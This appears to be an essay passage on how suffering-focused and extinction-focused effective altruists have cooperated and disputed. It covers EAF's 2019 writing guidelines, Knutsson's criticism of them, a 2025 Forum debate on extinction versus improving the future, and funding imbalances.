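According to *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*, the two groups had collaborated little before 2018, although both cared about AI. EAF decided to advocate its moral views less in public and do more research on s-risks. In May 2019 it held a workshop on preventing the worst outcomes from AI, with 21 researchers from organisations that included DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI. It also worked with Nick Beckstead, then at the large funder Open Philanthropy, on a pair of guidelines for writing about the far future.

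EAF's half was for people focused on suffering. Vollmer and colleagues worried about readers who combined three beliefs: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that people should maximise expected value by their own values even when this conflicts with common sense and everyone else's values, and that they should take their ideas literally and act on them in unconventional ways. EAF already discouraged the second belief and considered the third a core idea of effective altruism, so it asked writers to do less to spread the belief that the future will probably be more bad than good.

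In practice, this meant writing about ways to reduce s-risks without arguing that the future would be bad overall. Writers who did discuss whether it would be bad should go beyond academic norms in presenting the best opposing arguments, promote compromise, and put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. The advice covered everything from social media to scholarly publications. Where cooperation conflicted with honesty, writers were to choose honesty. Vollmer and colleagues added that most researchers focused on suffering expected the future to be very positive on empirical grounds, so they based their case for reducing s-risks mainly on moral assumptions or on how few people worked on the problem.

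The other half came from Beckstead, in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*. He asked extinction-focused writers to acknowledge that a surviving future might contain great suffering, and to state assumptions that suffering-focused people might reject, such as future lives being good on average. He also asked them not to give the impression that longtermism is only about preventing extinction, and suggested mentioning ways to prevent astronomical harm when the audience is receptive. MIRI, 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy, Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord were among those who endorsed his guidelines.

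In October 2019, Knutsson, who had worked at the Foundational Research Institute, published a long criticism of the two documents, neither of which was public. He objected that they were partly meant to influence, behind the scenes, which moral views people wrote about. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had awarded EAF $1 million in July 2019, that Beckstead was one of the two staff members who investigated the grant, and that the guidelines recommended citing Beckstead's own dissertation. Knutsson says that EAF essentially told him he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines, and that one of its directors asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted.

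He also doubted that fear of violence was the whole motive. Classical utilitarianism can imply that killing everyone would be right if happier beings took their place, yet nobody had asked its defenders to keep quiet about that implication. Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy and EAF whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. Open Philanthropy said it had nothing to add to its public description of the grant, and EAF said it could not share further information.

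EAF later published the guidelines. In the comments on its plans for 2020, it said that both sets had been sent out together and that the criticism had given readers an incomplete impression. One commenter still thought the trade was unequal, because people who value happiness and suffering equally already have reason to worry about astronomical suffering and concede little by mentioning it, while suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own views. EAF replied that both sets recommended discussing moral uncertainty, that balanced writing would be more persuasive, and that most people it had consulted were in favour. It promised to review the arrangement at the end of 2020.

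The dispute is about what extinction-focused writers would have done without the agreement. If they would have neglected s-risks, their promise was a real concession. EAF could point to some results, since it had been able to comment on important 80,000 Hours material and on Ord's forthcoming book. This access may have been worth more than a few pessimistic essays to people who mainly wanted to reduce s-risks, but the agreement may have been a loss for people who wanted to spread suffering-focused ethics.

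The text of the guidelines supports Knutsson's claim that they discouraged pessimistic arguments, although they didn't forbid such arguments. He suspects that money bought this restraint, based on the timing of the grant, private conversations and unanswered questions, but he says he lacks conclusive evidence for some of his claims. EAF could have avoided much of the suspicion by publishing the guidelines from the start, and scholars in particular need to know when a funder has an interest in what they leave out.

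### The debate week of March 2025

From 17 to 23 March 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum debated the statement that, "on the margin", lowering "the chance of our extinction" does more good than improving the futures in which we survive. According to the post *Announcing*, they voted by placing their avatars on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement. "On the margin" meant that voters should consider where the next undecided donor or talented person would do the most good.

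The wording caused trouble because a footnote defined "our" as all intelligent life originating from Earth, including machines. In a comment collected in *Existential Choices Debate Week*, MacAskill noted, as Cotton-Barratt did, that under this definition most AI safety work would count as improving the futures in which "we" survive. He expected few people who properly understood the statement to agree with it. At least one voter ignored the footnote and agreed with the statement based on the ordinary meaning of "our". The organisers considered counting a takeover by an AI without moral value as extinction, but another participant objected that people would disagree about which AIs had moral value.

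Many of those who agreed with the statement thought that preventing a single catastrophe was more feasible than improving the distant future. Several of those who disagreed doubted that a future without extinction would be good, or thought that few people were working to improve it. Voters' forecasts also differed widely. One put the chance of extinction within five years above 50%, while another put the chance of total extinction this century far below 1%.

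The organiser's wrap-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as an image rather than in figures. Even an exact count would be hard to interpret, because two people who both wanted to prevent an AI takeover could vote on opposite sides.

Some participants called the choice a false dichotomy because some work, such as promoting democracy, might help with both aims. One contributor thought that work with mixed purposes had more leverage over the future than work that improved it without making survival more likely. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva objected to holding the debate in public. He argued that few real projects fall clearly on one side and that discussing trade-offs with extinction could alienate potential allies.

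A year later, the Forum chose a debate question more relevant to finding joint projects. Tremlett (2026) announced in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* that users would debate in late March 2026 whether a world where AI goes well for humans will by default also go well for other sentient beings. Ordinary alignment work is a joint project if the answer is yes. Otherwise, s-risk advocates have to ask for protections for animals and digital minds as part of any deal.

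### Money, messages and survival-only projects

The groups still have very unequal resources. EAF's own fund made six grants totalling $221,306 in 2019, less than a quarter of the grant from Open Philanthropy. A small organisation may find it hard to bargain freely with a funder that can pay for most of its work. In the 2025 thread, one voter argued that suffering deserves more money because rich donors already worry about extinction. Another participant warned that always giving where others give least can amount to defecting against those donors' values, since it leaves them to pay for the goods everyone wants. A recent Forum post suggested that more than $37 billion from Anthropic and OpenAI could become available within a year, and advised charities to win over the evaluators whom the companies' staff trust. If so, those evaluators' moral views may affect which s-risk research gets funded.

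One supporter of a halt to advanced AI development wrote in the thread that they mainly wanted to prevent intense suffering, but thought warnings of human extinction would be more persuasive to the public. Allies can campaign for the same policy for different reasons without deceiving anyone, as long as they believe the reasons they give. But a movement that talks only about extinction may settle for a policy that keeps humans alive and leaves digital minds unprotected.

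Projects that only help humanity survive are the hardest to agree on. Gloor accepts that they can be part of a fair compromise because so many people care strongly about survival. He thinks supporters of survival work should, in return, offset some of the expected harm by funding efforts to reduce s-risks.

In the example, one s-risk-only project offsets four extinction-only projects, because its gain of 8 units cancels four losses of 2. The extinction-focused group gets 41 units from these five projects, or 8.2 per project. If it instead offsets seven extinction-only projects with two joint ones, it gets 84 units from nine projects, or about 9.3 per project. Both mixes leave the s-risk group with no net gain or loss, so the extinction-focused group has reason to prefer offsetting with joint projects. The s-risk group may reply that a fair deal should leave it better off, not just unharmed.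 Someone who shares Knutsson's concern about consent may refuse the exchange entirely, because the people a shelter puts at risk may not be the ones the offsetting project protects.
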